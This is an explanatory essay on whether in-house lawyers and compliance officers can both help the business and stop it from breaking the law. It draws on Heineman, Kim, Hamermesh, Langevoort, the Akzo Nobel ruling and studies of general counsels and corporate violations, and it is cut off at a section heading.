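# The partner and guardian roles of in-house lawyers and compliance officers, and what they imply for AI safety staff

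## What are the partner and guardian roles?

A general counsel, whom many companies call the chief legal officer, heads a company's legal department. A compliance officer is responsible for making sure that staff follow the law and the company's rules. Companies expect both officers to help the business sign contracts and release products, but also to stop it when it is about to break the law or do something wrong. Lawyers call the first task the partner role and the second the guardian role, and they have long argued about whether one person can do both.

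Safety staff at AI developers are in a similar position to in-house lawyers and compliance officers, though their job is much newer. They look for dangers in their employer's models and try to reduce them, and some seek influence by making themselves useful to the product teams, which build and release what the company sells.

### One contract, two jobs

In an invented case, a company sells scheduling software to hospitals. On a Tuesday, its sales chief brings the general counsel a $40 million contract with a group of state hospitals abroad. He wants it signed by Friday, when the quarter ends. The draft is 90 pages long, and the hospitals' lawyers object to the liability clause. Page 71 includes a 12% commission for a local distributor that nobody at headquarters has heard of.

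In the partner role, a lawyer helps business leaders reach their commercial goals, for example by finding a lawful way to do a deal. In this case, she would cut the draft down, settle the liability clause by phone and chase the approvals. In the guardian role, she makes sure the company acts lawfully and with integrity, even if its managers object, so she needs to find out who owns the distributor. If the owner is the brother of the official who chose the software, the commission may be a bribe, and the contract cannot go ahead in this form. Because the deal needs her approval, she is also a gatekeeper, someone who can prevent misconduct by withholding approval or cooperation.

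She has three days for all of this, so time spent on the liability clause leaves less for the distributor. The sales chief will remember which of the two she seemed more interested in.

### Heineman's account

The names of the two roles come from Ben Heineman, General Electric's general counsel from 1987 to 2003. In *Caught in the Middle*, Heineman (2007) called reconciling them the greatest challenge inside lawyers face. He was writing after Enron and other scandals in which, in his view, company lawyers had missed the key decisions or failed to ask hard questions about them.

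Heineman split the partner role into two parts. The first is legal work that speeds up the business, such as negotiating deals and simplifying contracts. The second is joining business discussions as an informed colleague, who might ask, for example, whether the company can support hospitals eight time zones away.

In Heineman's account, the guardian role starts with refusing to be hurried. The lawyer has to find the facts and analyze them while the chief executive, and often everyone else in the meeting, wants an answer now. If the sales chief proposed dividing up the hospital market with a competitor, the lawyer would say no immediately. But many questions fall in a grey area, where the rules neither clearly allow nor clearly forbid the conduct. For these, Heineman would lay out several options that he considered lawful but that carried different amounts of legal, ethical and reputational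 risk, and then recommend one. For the hospital contract, the general counsel might offer to sign on Friday without the distributor, to sign but hold back the commission until someone has checked who owns the distributor, or to investigate first and give up on signing this quarter.

Heineman also thought that managers take a warning better from a lawyer who has helped them before. Critics such as John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, doubt that anyone so exposed to pressure from managers can stay independent, that is, able to form and voice a judgement without being influenced by what managers want to hear.

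Heineman described three companies to show how much a general counsel's position depends on the chief executive and the board. In the first, both care about integrity, and the general counsel needs courage but has support. In the second, the chief executive is the problem but the board is sound, so she can take the matter to the board, though Heineman expected she would probably have to leave afterwards on fair terms. In the third, both ignore her report of serious illegality, and she may have to resign and give up unvested pay. Heineman conceded that Coffee might accuse him of defining away the problem of independence in the first two cases, and replied that he had defined the problem. That is a good answer if most companies resemble the first two, but Heineman had no count, only an impression that such companies were becoming more common.

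By 2010, in *The General Counsel as Lawyer-Statesman*, Heineman had added two questions, first "Is it legal?" and ultimately whether it is right. Suppose the distributor turns out to be an honest firm with an honest fee, but another clause lets the software company keep patients' records indefinitely and use them to build other products. This is legal in the hospitals' country but would be illegal in the company's home country. The general counsel still has to consider whether it is right. Heineman gives similar examples, such as companies that refuse to pay bribes even where no law forbids it.

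Heineman's 2016 book *The Inside Counsel Revolution* repeats the two questions but argues for fusing the roles, whereas in 2007 he had mostly written of reconciling them. He thought the general counsel should sit in the meetings on strategy, budgets, deals and new products, where she can both help and object. She may slow a decision down until the facts are in, and occasionally she has to say no. She may never weigh the profits of breaking the law against the chance of getting caught. Heineman wanted her to be one important voice of conscience among several, under the chief executive, rather than the conscience of the company.

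He was frank about the obstacles, which include overbearing bosses, pressure from the group, fear of retribution and worry about pay. He concluded that a lawyer's ability to play both roles ultimately depends on the chief executive wanting such a lawyer. This is an uncomfortable conclusion because the chief executive is also the person the guardian may one day have to stop. His account is a prescription based on doing the job at one very large company, and it doesn't establish how often anyone manages to combine the two roles.

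### Who the client is

The general counsel's client is the company, though the sales chief may think of her as his lawyer. Under the American Bar Association's *Rule 1.13* (2023), a model for the states' rules, a lawyer employed by an organization represents the organization, which acts through people authorized to act for it. Under Ohio's version, *Ohio R. Prof'l. Cond. 1.13* (2024), the lawyer owes allegiance to the organization "and not to any constituent", a term that covers owners, directors, officers and employees. Heineman said in ACC Docket's *Interview with Ben Heineman* that "you don't represent the CEO."

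The principle affects what a lawyer must do when somebody is about to break the law. If she knows that an employee intends a violation that could count as the company's own and is likely to injure it substantially, the North Carolina State Bar's *Rule 1.13 Organization as Client* requires her to do what is in the company's best interest, which normally includes taking the matter higher up. This duty depends on what she knows, so it doesn't apply to a general counsel who never asks who owns the distributor and therefore doesn't know that anything is wrong. Ohio's rule also covers what a lawyer reasonably should know, so a lawyer there is less protected if she doesn't ask.

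The position is clear on paper, but in practice managers tell the lawyer what the company wants, and Heineman observed in 2007 that they "invariably think their interests and the company's are the same". The sales chief sees Friday's signature as revenue for the company rather than as his bonus. He is largely right, which makes him harder to argue with than a dishonest manager would be.

Managers also have power over the lawyer's own future. Unlike a law firm, an inside lawyer has only one client, and the people who speak for it usually decide on her hiring, pay and dismissal. Heineman thought that depending mainly on one person, the chief executive, was still the greatest risk of the job. The reporting line, meaning the person or body to whom an employee answers, usually runs to the chief executive. The *2026 ACC Chief Legal Officers Survey* (Association of Corporate Counsel, 2026), which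 covered 1,049 chief legal officers in 43 countries, found that a record 84% reported directly to the chief executive. Direct reporting to the board had dropped from 7% in 2024 to 1%, though 52% kept a direct line of communication with the board. If the chief executive has promised investors a good quarter, a general counsel who delays the hospital contract makes it harder for her own boss to keep that promise.

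### Cops, counsel and entrepreneurs

Lawyers respond to this position in different ways. Robert Nelson and Laura Beth Nielsen interviewed inside lawyers at large American companies in the mid-1990s. In their 2000 article, *Cops, Counsel, and Entrepreneurs*, they sorted 42 of these lawyers, from 22 companies, into three types.

Cops give legal advice and avoid business advice. They check that managers comply, and they can say no or take a concern to a manager's boss. The model cop was a vice president at a chemical company, hired from outside after a career in government and private practice. He told managers that he could not forbid them from doing anything, only warn them that they might go to prison. With the hospital contract, a cop would find page 71 and ask about the distributor but have no opinion on the price.

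Counsel mix legal advice with advice on business and ethics. Nelson and Nielsen's example was a bank's general counsel, also its chief compliance officer, who estimated that he spent a tenth of his time practising law. He thought his job was to persuade managers to make the decision he considered right, and he admitted to misleading some of them to do so. Almost nobody else in the study admitted this. Misleading managers is an odd way to act as a guardian, since those who discovered it would have good reason to stop trusting his advice.

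Entrepreneurs treat law as a way to make money. The example was a general counsel under 40 who became animated when he described the size of his deals and would have been happy never to handle another criminal investigation. He talked about an older colleague, "Bill", who had been the company's conscience in its early years and had become unpopular for it. He thought his own generation had less need for someone like Bill. An entrepreneur would have the hospital contract ready by Thursday and might suggest selling to the neighbouring country on the same terms.

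Nelson and Nielsen classed about 17% of the 42 lawyers as cops, 33% as entrepreneurs and 50% as counsel. They called the results preliminary. The shares are uncertain because the sample was not random, only seven lawyers were cops, and the counsel group included everyone who did not clearly fit another. Nelson and Nielsen also found that the same lawyer moves between types as circumstances change, so the hospital company's general counsel could be an entrepreneur about the liability clause and a cop about the distributor on the same day.

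The interviews are more informative about why few lawyers want to look like cops. One lawyer explained that managers come in asking "will you help me execute my deal?" and will go elsewhere or do without lawyers if they meet a policeman. Others described managers who looked for the most lenient lawyer in the legal department. Almost every lawyer could imagine going over management's head to stop a deal, but few could recall having done it. Their companies may rarely have given them cause, as several insisted, or they may seldom have acted as guardians when they had something to lose. Interviews with the lawyers themselves cannot show which explanation is right.

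### How the general counsel rose

In-house lawyers once lacked the standing to stop anything. The Practice's *The In-House Counsel Movement* (2016) cites a 1989 account by the legal scholar Robert Rosen, in which they had risen in under 20 years from marginal "house counsel" ("house" as in "house pet") to pivotal figures. Companies began hiring general counsel from senior government posts and leading law firms, and paid enough to get them. Over time the general counsel often replaced the senior partner of an outside firm as the chief executive's main legal adviser.

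Morse, Wang and Wu (2016), in *Executive Lawyers*, measured part of this rise using filings from companies in the S&P 1500, an index of large, medium and small American firms. A general counsel was among the top-paid executives at 33% of the companies in 1995 and at 44% in 2012. The share that had a general counsel as a corporate officer, at any pay rank, rose from 66% to 81%. Average pay for these top-paid general counsels nearly tripled after inflation, from $631,000 to $1.85 million.

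The climb has continued. In *How the C-Suite Is Evolving*, Tonello, Hodgson and colleagues counted 1,390 legal executives among the top-paid officers that companies in the broader Russell 3000 index disclosed in 2025, up from 1,154 in 2021. Their count includes corporate secretaries and compliance chiefs, so it can't be read as a continuation of the earlier series. The median pay of chief legal officers at S&P 500 companies rose from $3.3 million in 2022 to $4.2 million in 2025, according to the Conference Board figures in Georgia CEO's *As Chief Legal Officers Face More Pressure, Pay Rises and External Hiring* (2026).

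As in-house lawyers have risen in rank, the idea of their job has changed. The Association of Corporate Counsel, which represents them, reported with evident approval in 2026 that chief legal officers had moved well past a reactive "gatekeeper" role. More of them worried about barriers to growth (20%) than about litigation (4%), and the association concluded that their outlook was "now fully aligned with the organization's market-facing goals". That alignment is a success for a partner, but a guardian is useful mainly when she is not aligned with those goals.

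### Where the compliance officer came from

The separate role of compliance officer owes much to American criminal sentencing. Under federal law a company is generally liable for crimes its employees commit on its behalf. In the 1980s Congress worried that companies could treat the fines as a cost of doing business. *The Organizational Sentencing Guidelines* (Grilli, Maass and Ray, 2022) describes how the US Sentencing Commission, which sets sentencing policy for federal courts, responded. From November 1, 1991, a convicted company could get a lower fine if it had run an effective programme to prevent and detect crime, and faced a higher one if its leaders had joined in or tolerated the offence. To qualify under the original wording, which the Commission's *Amendment 673* shows beside its replacement, a company had to put specific senior people in charge of compliance.

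After Enron and the other accounting scandals, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002 and ordered the Commission to make sure its rules were tough enough. The Commission had already appointed a group to review them. The 2004 version of the rules, which comes close to describing the modern compliance officer's job, also requires a company to give someone day-to-day responsibility for the programme, with adequate resources, appropriate authority and direct access to the board. The company must also promote a culture of ethical conduct as well as obedience to the law.

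Courts have almost never granted the discount. Grilli and colleagues found that 11 of the 4,946 organizations sentenced between fiscal years 1992 and 2021 received it. This doesn't show that the programmes are useless, because companies with good ones may seldom reach a sentencing hearing, and 70% of those convicted had fewer than 50 employees. Grilli and colleagues consider the main achievement to be the number of organizations that adopted the Commission's criteria as their standard.

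The main difference between a lawyer's work and a compliance officer's is that the lawyer advises on individual matters as they arise, such as a contract, while the compliance officer runs a continuing system. Professional rules bind the lawyer personally. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's criteria for compliance systems are addressed to the company, and they don't require the compliance officer to be a lawyer. The system consists of written standards, training, audits, a channel through which staff can report wrongdoing without fear, and discipline for those who ignore the standards. For example, the Commission says that a company whose sales staff are allowed to set prices must have procedures to prevent and detect price-fixing.

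At the software company, the compliance officer should have done most of the work on the hospital contract before Tuesday. The company would have caught the distributor months earlier if the sales staff had known and followed a rule against promising a commission before someone has checked the recipient's ownership. After the signing, the compliance officer would audit where the 12% went. In the 2026 survey, however, 64% of chief legal officers oversaw compliance, so the person checking the distributor may well work for the person trying to close the deal by Friday.

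## Does closeness to management help or harm a guardian?

The general counsel in the hospital case found out about the distributor three days before the signing. If the sales chief had mentioned it over lunch in the spring, she could have asked who owned it before anyone promised it 12%. Whether he would have told her depends partly on what he thinks of her. Defenders of the partner role expect him to confide in a colleague who has helped him before. Critics reply that a lawyer who has become that kind of colleague may not want to ask him who owns the distributor.

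### Access and dependence

According to the access argument for closeness, managers trust a lawyer who helps them reach their goals, so they tell her about plans early. Plans are easy to change at that stage, because nobody has signed them, announced them or counted on a bonus from them. She therefore prevents more wrongdoing than a lawyer who sees only finished contracts. If Heineman is right that managers take warnings better from someone who has helped them, she will also be more persuasive.

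Closeness to management helps a guardian only if managers are open with her because they trust her, and not just because they need her approval. They have to tell her about their dangerous plans as well as the harmless ones. She also has to be willing to object once she knows, which is easy to overlook because the rest of the argument is about managers.

The dependence argument also starts from the lawyer's helpfulness. A lawyer who makes herself useful to managers comes to rely on them for her pay, her place in important meetings and their good opinion of her. This biases her judgement, so that she asks fewer questions or finds more conduct lawful. Managers can then show the board her approval, which she would have given almost regardless of the facts. The argument assumes that the pressure is strong enough to matter in serious cases, that professional rules and fear for her own licence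 don't offset it, and that other people keep relying on her approval, since it would mislead nobody if everybody knew it was worthless.

Both arguments can be true of the same lawyer. Suppose managers come up with 100 unlawful plans. A close lawyer hears about 80 of them in time and stops 30% of those, or 24. A distant lawyer hears about only 40 in time but stops 70% of them, or 28. If the close lawyer stopped 40% instead, the total would be 32, more than the distant lawyer's 28. The dispute is therefore about how much closeness raises the share of plans she hears about and how much it lowers the share of those she is willing to stop.

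### Kim's three pressures

Sung Hui Kim, a law professor at UCLA, thinks willingness is the bigger problem. In *The Banality of Fraud*, Kim (2005) argued that ordinary people go along with corporate fraud because their situation distorts their judgement. She called this the banality hypothesis and argued against the venality hypothesis, which blames fraud on a few bad people.

Kim describes three roles that put different pressures on inside lawyers. As employees, they feel pressure to obey. An inside lawyer has only one client, and if she loses it she loses her salary, her insurance and perhaps a large amount of unvested pay. Even a lawyer who feels safe has to justify her department's budget, and Kim thought the easiest way was to help with the deals managers wanted. As faithful agents, lawyers feel pressure to align themselves with the people they serve, so the general counsel may start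 to see the hospital contract as the sales chief does. As team players, they feel pressure to conform, and they don't want colleagues to blame them for a bad quarter because they objected to page 71 of the contract.

Kim proposed three reforms to match. A committee of independent directors would oversee the legal department in place of the chief executive. The law would protect inside lawyers from retaliation and let them use the company's confidential information to prove it in court. Companies would limit pay in shares or options, whose value depends on the share price. She didn't expect anyone to enact all this soon, and she conceded that no reporting line would remove the pressure to be a team player.

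Stephen Bainbridge, also at UCLA, described the problem similarly in *Corporate Lawyers as Gatekeepers* (2012). He pointed out that a general counsel normally depends on the chief executive to keep her job, even where the board formally appoints her. He quoted the court-appointed examiner in Enron's bankruptcy, who found that its lawyers had seen themselves as "an implementer, not a counselor". They answered the narrow question in front of them or wrote up the transaction. Bainbridge thought lawyers' incentives and biases inclined them to ignore problems, though he did not think they were generally corrupt.

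### Hamermesh's trusted friend

Lawrence Hamermesh, a scholar of corporate law, called Kim's reforms radical. His essay *Who Let You into the House?* appeared in the Wisconsin Law Review's 2012 symposium issue, *The Changing Role and Nature of In-House Counsel*. Kim quoted it at length in her reply, though she picked the passages she wanted to attack.

Hamermesh feared that managers would stop talking informally with a general counsel they saw as a "cop" or "gatekeeper". He asked whether a manager facing fines or prison would be more comfortable confiding in a close friend or a policeman, and whether the manager would more readily accept advice to stop from that friend or from an enforcer worried about her own liability.

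He also wanted independence, but by gentler means. The company would keep stating that it expected its general counsel to be independent. Boards would encourage the chief executive to consult independent directors about choosing and paying her, and those directors would meet her regularly without managers present. The chief executive would stay in control. Kim commented that a reform can lack side effects because it has no effect at all, and that the main verb in these proposals was "encourage".

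People often confide in a friend because they expect the friend to keep quiet, so the answers to Hamermesh's questions are less obvious than they seem. Kim (2016), in *Inside Lawyers*, asked what the manager is supposed to have "trust and confidence" in. The lawyer can't promise him secrecy, because the company decides whether to disclose what he tells her. If he is planning a serious violation, his interests and the company's are opposed, and she may have to report him to the board or testify against him. According to a standard guide to in-house practice, she should give him a "corporate Miranda warning" (named after the caution American police give to suspects), telling him that she acts for the company and cannot promise him confidentiality or loyalty.

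This objection is strong against treating friendship as a way of getting confessions, but weaker against ordinary closeness, because most useful information isn't a confession. A sales chief who says over lunch that he has found a local firm that wants 12% may see nothing wrong with it, and so have nothing to hide. A lawyer he likes may hear more of these remarks because they have lunch together more often.

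### Will managers stop confiding?

Practising lawyers have raised the same worry as Hamermesh about gatekeeping duties in general. *Why I Believe Professor Kim Is Asking The Wrong Question About Gatekeepers* objects that such duties divide the lawyer's loyalty and invite breaches of confidentiality. Many managers are already inclined to avoid lawyers. Bainbridge quoted the sports agent Mark McCormack, who thought it was often best to keep lawyers out of a deal. Some of Nelson and Nielsen's interviewees also said that managers avoid lawyers who act like police.

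Kim began her reply by asking for evidence for Hamermesh's claim that access to information rises with trust. By her account, the only support he cited was a blog post about Facebook privacy settings, whose author let close friends see all his photos and business associates only a few. Kim noted that a company lawyer is presumably a business associate. She conceded that hardly any relevant data existed, so her own forecast had no better support.

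She then argued that Hamermesh was worrying about one source of information out of four. A lawyer can hear about wrongdoing from the people responsible or from others, and in casual conversation or through official channels. In the hospital case, the four might look like this:

| | From the people responsible | From anyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Informal | The sales chief mentions the distributor over lunch | An accountant asks her in the corridor why the commission is so high |
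| Formal | He submits the contract and she questions him about page 71 | The audit department reports payments to an unknown firm |

A guardian who loses managers' trust mainly loses what they would have said informally, over lunch. Kim doubted that guilty managers revealed much in such conversations anyway, and cited a remark by Bainbridge and a co-author that people who commit fraud on purpose rarely consult their lawyers. Cynthia Cooper, the head of internal audit at the telecoms company WorldCom, first heard about the accounting fraud there from one of its victims, the manager of the wireless division. Corporate accounting had taken $400 million from his reserve account to raise the company's reported income.

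The WorldCom story shows that information can come from elsewhere, but it also shows a weakness in Kim's reply, because the $400 million had already moved by the time Cooper heard. The access argument is about hearing of a plan while it is still easy to change, and the four sources differ a lot in timing. An audit usually finds a payment after somebody has made it. Kim expected other employees to speak up more if the board oversaw the legal department, because it would show that directors took compliance seriously. Employees might speak up more, but they can only report what they have already noticed.

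Kim also denied that lawyers under her system would turn into police. Directors could still dismiss them for being difficult, and they would still want to get on with their colleagues. She pointed out that since 2002 lawyers had been free to report certain unresolved violations by listed companies to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, and that as of 2016 no lawyer was known to have done so. Auditors, who have a legal duty to report, made only 29 reports between 1995 and 2003, although almost 12,000 companies were registered with the SEC in 1999.

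These figures describe people working under the arrangements that Kim blames for their silence, so they don't show how a protected lawyer would behave. Kim's position also requires the general counsel to remain pleasant enough that managers keep talking to her, yet become much more willing to stop them in a serious case. A manager with something serious to hide would care mostly about the risk of being stopped. Kim can answer that such a manager wasn't going to confide in the general counsel anyway, which may be right for deliberate fraud. That answer is less convincing for a manager who is uneasy about a plan and hasn't decided yet.

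Her main example is General Motors, which recalled 2.6 million vehicles in 2014, eleven years late, because of a faulty ignition switch. By October 2015, 124 deaths had been attributed to the switch. Several of the company's lawyers had known for years about airbags that failed to open in fatal crashes, but nobody told the general counsel about a possible recall until December 2013. Kim sees this as a failure of will, since the legal department had the facts. It did have many of them, but the company's own investigation found that the lawyers handling the cases had not connected the switch with the airbags. The general counsel himself lacked information because his own staff hadn't passed it on. Kim suggests that these lawyers had acted as the managers' friends, but her evidence is little more than their long service and one lawyer's reputation as a trusted safety lawyer.

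### Facts and values

Some of this disagreement is about facts that researchers could in principle measure. Kim and Hamermesh make different guesses about whether managers talk less to a lawyer whom the board supervises, how much of the important information comes from those managers, and how often friendly persuasion works. They also differ on whether a lawyer with more protection would use it.

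Kim and Hamermesh also disagree about what a lawyer is for. In Hamermesh's model, the lawyer mainly advises and managers decide. Kim thinks a lawyer is responsible for a serious danger until someone has fixed it, so telling the engineers about a defect and waiting for them isn't enough. Suppose having a lawyer close to management gave a company better advice on a thousand ordinary contracts but let through one more fatal defect. Kim and Hamermesh could agree on those effects and still disagree about whether the company should want such a lawyer.

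The practising lawyer also objects to divided loyalty on principle, arguing that the legal system works best when a lawyer represents one party and not "society as a whole". This is a fair objection to making lawyers report to a regulator. It is a much weaker objection to having them report to the board, because a lawyer who bypasses the sales chief and goes to the directors is still serving her client, the company.

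### Langevoort's slippery slope

Kim's pressures are easiest to picture in a lawyer who sees a problem but is afraid to raise it. Donald Langevoort, a Georgetown law professor who once worked at the SEC, has spent decades studying lawyers who don't see the problem. His *Gatekeepers, Cultural Captives, or Knaves?* (2019) recalls Clark Clifford, a revered Washington lawyer accused of knowingly helping a foreign bank break American disclosure rules. Clifford had admitted in an interview that anyone hearing the facts would think him either venal or incredibly stupid, but by most accounts he was neither. Langevoort's explanation is that a lawyer can get so close to a client that he misses what would be plain from further away.

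On his account this happens gradually. A lawyer approves something slightly doubtful, finds reasons why it is fine, and then judges the next request against it. Suppose the software company paid a distributor a 5% commission two years ago, with full paperwork, and 9% last year, with less. A 12% commission to a firm nobody has checked now looks like a small step. If nothing bad happened after the earlier payments, the lawyers who approved them probably gained a reputation for getting things done, and others copied them.

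Langevoort thought lawyers were especially prone to this because the law is often vague enough to read in the client's favour, people cheat more readily for others than for themselves, and lawyers like to think of themselves as problem-solvers. His evidence comes mostly from other groups. Catherine Schrand and Sarah Zechman studied companies in trouble with the SEC and found that many had started with aggressive but defensible accounting and gradually crossed into misreporting. In another study, bankers cheated more if researchers first reminded them of their profession. Langevoort knew of no comparable experiment with lawyers.

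If he is right, both sides have a problem. Kim's protections help a lawyer who would speak up if it were safe, but not one whose standards have shifted so that she sees nothing to report. Early information doesn't help her either, because when she hears about the distributor in the spring, it sounds normal to her. Outsiders and newcomers might notice more, at least until they have been there for a few years.

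Langevoort wasn't sure of his own theory. Two British researchers, Steven Vaughan and Emma Oakley, had talked to lawyers at elite London firms, who said openly that ethics beyond obeying the law had little to do with their work. This made him wonder whether he had mistaken some conscious indifference for blind spots. He also gave the access argument some support. Companies now often hire outside lawyers for single tasks, which he thought left them without the familiarity and credibility they needed to take a strong ethical stand. He was more hopeful about general counsel, depending on how the company was run and how it paid them.

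### Akzo Nobel

The European Union's highest court had to decide whether an in-house lawyer is independent enough for legal professional privilege, the rule that protects a client's communications with its lawyer. Under an earlier judgment, *AM&S*, the privilege covered only independent lawyers. The legal scholar Laurel Terry recounts that in February 2003 the European Commission ordered Akzo Nobel Chemicals and Akcros Chemicals to submit to an investigation of possible anti-competitive practices. The companies invoked the privilege to keep communications with an in-house lawyer from the investigators.

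In September 2010 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled against them. It held that an in-house lawyer's economic dependence on his employer, and his close ties with it, left him less independent than an outside lawyer. The lawyer in the case belonged to the Dutch bar and had the same professional duties as lawyers in private practice, but that did not change the result. Jones Day's *European Court of Justice Upholds Judgment that EU Legal Professional Privilege* (2010) quotes the court's reasoning that an employee's position does not allow him "to ignore the commercial strategies pursued by his employer". The lawyer was also the company's competition law coordinator, and Constantine Cannon's *EU Top Court Says No Attorney-Client Privilege For In-House Counsel* notes that the court thought such extra tasks tightened his ties to the company, which is close to the dependence argument.

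Employed lawyers objected. Mirza Ahmad, who led an association of council lawyers, said in Local Government Lawyer's *Are In-House Lawyers Privileged?* that in-house lawyers constantly gave robust and independent advice. Mondaq's *Long-running battle ends in denial of legal privilege for in-house lawyers* called the test clear-cut but criticised it for ignoring the professional rules that bind many of them. The companies had also argued that without privilege their lawyers would find it much harder to run compliance programmes with staff. This is the candour objection again, but privilege explains better than friendship why managers confide in lawyers. A manager has a good reason not to email his lawyer about a doubtful price agreement if the Commission can read the email.

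The court was defining a legal category and didn't need to measure how often either kind of lawyer stops a client. Outside lawyers also depend on clients for money, and Bainbridge noted that a company can easily replace its law firm. The available comparisons are mixed. In a 1995 survey that Kim cited, 20% of lawyers at large firms and 9% of inside lawyers said they had ever refused work that conflicted with their personal values. This fits the court's view, although few in either group had refused, and a conflict with personal values isn't the same as a client breaking the law. By 2021, however, Kim had come to a different view. In a passage quoted in *Professor Asks The Wrong Question About Lawyers' Role*, she judged general counsel to be effective though conflicted gatekeepers and thought outside lawyers might press clients less to comply.

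### What each argument predicts

Almost everyone in this debate accepts that closeness does some good and some harm. The arguments become testable when they say which effect is larger:

| What to look at | If access matters more | If dependence matters more |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that bring the general counsel into top management | They break fewer rules | They break as many or more, especially where managers profit |
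| A general counsel who moves from the chief executive's supervision to the board's | She hears less from managers, and later | She objects more often, and at higher cost to managers |
| Lawyers at companies caught in scandals | Most found out too late | Many knew, and kept quiet or approved |
| Plans that a close lawyer has approved | They go wrong less often than other plans | They go wrong about as often as other plans |
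| Grey-area advice over the years | She steers managers to safer options | She finds more and more conduct acceptable |

The results could differ by type of wrongdoing, which an average over all violations would not show. A lawyer close to management might be very good at catching honest mistakes, which managers have no reason to hide from her, but poor at stopping something the chief executive badly wants.

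Scandals are also a biased source of evidence, because a lawyer's failures are better documented than her successes. Investigators may write hundreds of pages about a fraud she approved, but there is usually no record of the lunch where she persuaded a sales chief not to use a distributor, and even he may forget that he considered it.

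## Do companies with a powerful general counsel break fewer rules?

Researchers in accounting and finance avoid some of this bias by studying thousands of listed American companies, most of which never had a scandal. They compare companies whose general counsel belongs to top management with those where the general counsel ranks lower or there is none. If access matters more than dependence, companies with a powerful general counsel should break fewer rules.

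The answer may depend on the kind of rule. A general counsel has some sign-off duties, such as signing certain SEC filings, where a named person must approve something before it goes ahead and may be held personally responsible for it. Much of her other legal work is monitoring, or watching for legal risks that no rule requires her to approve one by one, such as a new product that might infringe a competitor's patent. In a busy week she has to finish the filing but can put off the patent question.

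### Hiring a lawyer into top management

Morse and colleagues applied this distinction to S&P 1500 companies from 1995 to 2012. They counted a compliance failure, meaning a failed sign-off duty, in a given year if the SEC later pursued the company for misstating that year's accounts or accused one of its executives of insider trading. They counted a monitoring failure if shareholders brought a fraud class action that the court didn't dismiss, or if the company paid to settle another lawsuit, such as a patent or labour dispute.

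Of the companies that hired a lawyer into top management, 3.5% had an accounting violation in the year before the hire, compared with 2.0% of companies that had no such lawyer. The hiring companies also had more debt and were less profitable. Because of these existing differences, a simple comparison of violation rates would have been misleading and might have suggested that lawyers cause violations.

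Morse and colleagues dealt with this by matching. For each company that hired a lawyer, they looked for three in the same broad industry and year that hadn't hired one but seemed about equally likely to, based on size, debt, profits, past violations and other features. This gave them 536 hiring companies and 792 matched ones.

They then compared how much each group changed, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose violations fall from 6 to 3 in every 100 hiring companies, and from 6 to 5 in every 100 matched companies. The matched companies show that violations were falling anyway, perhaps because the SEC had become stricter, so only the additional fall of 2 in the hiring companies can be due to the lawyer.

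Morse and colleagues compared the two years before the hiring with the two years after. Relative to the matched companies, compliance failures fell by about 50% and monitoring failures by about 32%. Both kinds were rare to begin with. Over two years, about three fewer hiring companies in 100 had an accounting violation, and one or two fewer had an insider-trading case.

These percentages are uncertain because they are based on such small numbers. The study's standard errors imply that the true reduction could be anywhere from about 5% to 95% for accounting violations and from about 1% to 60% for securities fraud. So there is decent evidence that both kinds of failure fell, but not that compliance improved more than monitoring. When Morse and colleagues left out the class actions that overlapped with an SEC accounting case, the fall in the remaining ones was no longer statistically significant.

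The results may also reflect which companies choose to hire such a lawyer. Morse and colleagues argued that companies hire one when they expect trouble, which would mean the results understate what lawyers achieve. But a board trying to clean up a company might hire a lawyer along with a new finance chief and better auditors, and the lawyer would then get credit for the effects of all three. Morse and colleagues found no increase in independent directors, institutional shareholders or shareholder rights around the time companies hired a lawyer. This makes a general clean-up less likely, though their measures wouldn't detect a new finance chief.

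Some of the fall in lawsuits may be a return to normal. Even after matching, the hiring companies started with slightly more general lawsuits (7.8% a year against 6.0%) and slightly more securities fraud (5.4% against 4.0%). These gaps could be chance, but a company usually does better after an unusually bad year, whoever it hires.

Morse and colleagues also counted a company as hiring a lawyer only if the lawyer stayed for at least three years, which would make lawyers look somewhat better than they are. If a general counsel lost her job over a scandal in her second year, her company was left out of the hiring group and its failure didn't count against lawyers. The effect is probably modest, because a fraud typically takes about a year and a half to come to light and the SEC needs another year or two to investigate, so many lawyers would pass the three-year mark before anyone blamed them.

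Among companies with few institutional shareholders, hiring a lawyer was associated with 5.7 fewer accounting violations per 100 companies, compared with 0.9 fewer where institutions owned more of the shares. This is some evidence against the dependence argument, which implies that a lawyer would do least where few outsiders are watching the managers. However, board oversight is the safeguard Kim cares about most, and companies with less independent boards did not improve more on accounting.

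### Lawyers who change companies

The same study followed general counsels who moved from one company to another. Morse and colleagues first estimated each company's usual rate of violations and its trend, then tested whether knowing who the general counsel was helped explain the remaining variation. If violations tend to change when a particular lawyer arrives or leaves, some of the difference between companies must come from the lawyers.

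The general counsel's identity explained a further 4.5 percentage points of the variation in compliance failures and 7.2 points of the variation in monitoring failures, but only 1.8 points for business measures such as investment and patents. Averaged over all the measures, general counsels mattered about half as much as chief executives.

These numbers show that it matters who has the job, but not whether powerful general counsels make companies break fewer rules. A general counsel who increases violations at every company he joins affects the numbers as much as one who reduces them. Lawyers who change companies may also be unusual, since a company might hire one away because of an exceptional record. The result is mainly useful as evidence against the suspicion that general counsels are only for show, because if they were, replacing one with another shouldn't change how often a company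 breaks the law.

### Aggressive but legal

Hopkins, Maydew and Venkatachalam (2015), in *Corporate General Counsel and Financial Reporting Quality*, were more suspicious of powerful lawyers. The SEC had recently investigated several prominent frauds in which general counsels faced lawsuits or indictments. Hopkins and colleagues wanted to know whether high pay compromises a lawyer's judgement, so they compared companies whose general counsel was among the five best-paid officers with other companies.

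Companies with a highly paid general counsel had lower-quality financial reports and more aggressive accounting. One example was the litigation reserve, the money a company sets aside for lawsuits it expects to lose. The general counsel usually knows better than anyone how those lawsuits are going. If she is optimistic, the reserve shrinks and reported profit rises, and an outsider can hardly prove that she was too optimistic.

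Yet the same companies were good at staying within the accounting rules. Hopkins and colleagues concluded that highly paid lawyers tolerate moderately aggressive accounting but stop it before it breaks securities law and endangers their own position. *The Role of General Counsels in the Implementation of Changes in Accounting Estimates* (Yu, Bae and Lee, 2026) mentions a lawyer who allegedly went further. In 2016 the SEC charged the general counsel of RPM International with fraud because the company had neither disclosed nor set money aside for a looming loss from a government investigation, which it settled for $60.9 million.

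The conclusion about motives is a guess, though a reasonable one. Although company accounts can show that reported profits were flattering but lawful, they can't show whether the general counsel considered her own position or even saw the reserve before it was final.

### One cent short of the forecast

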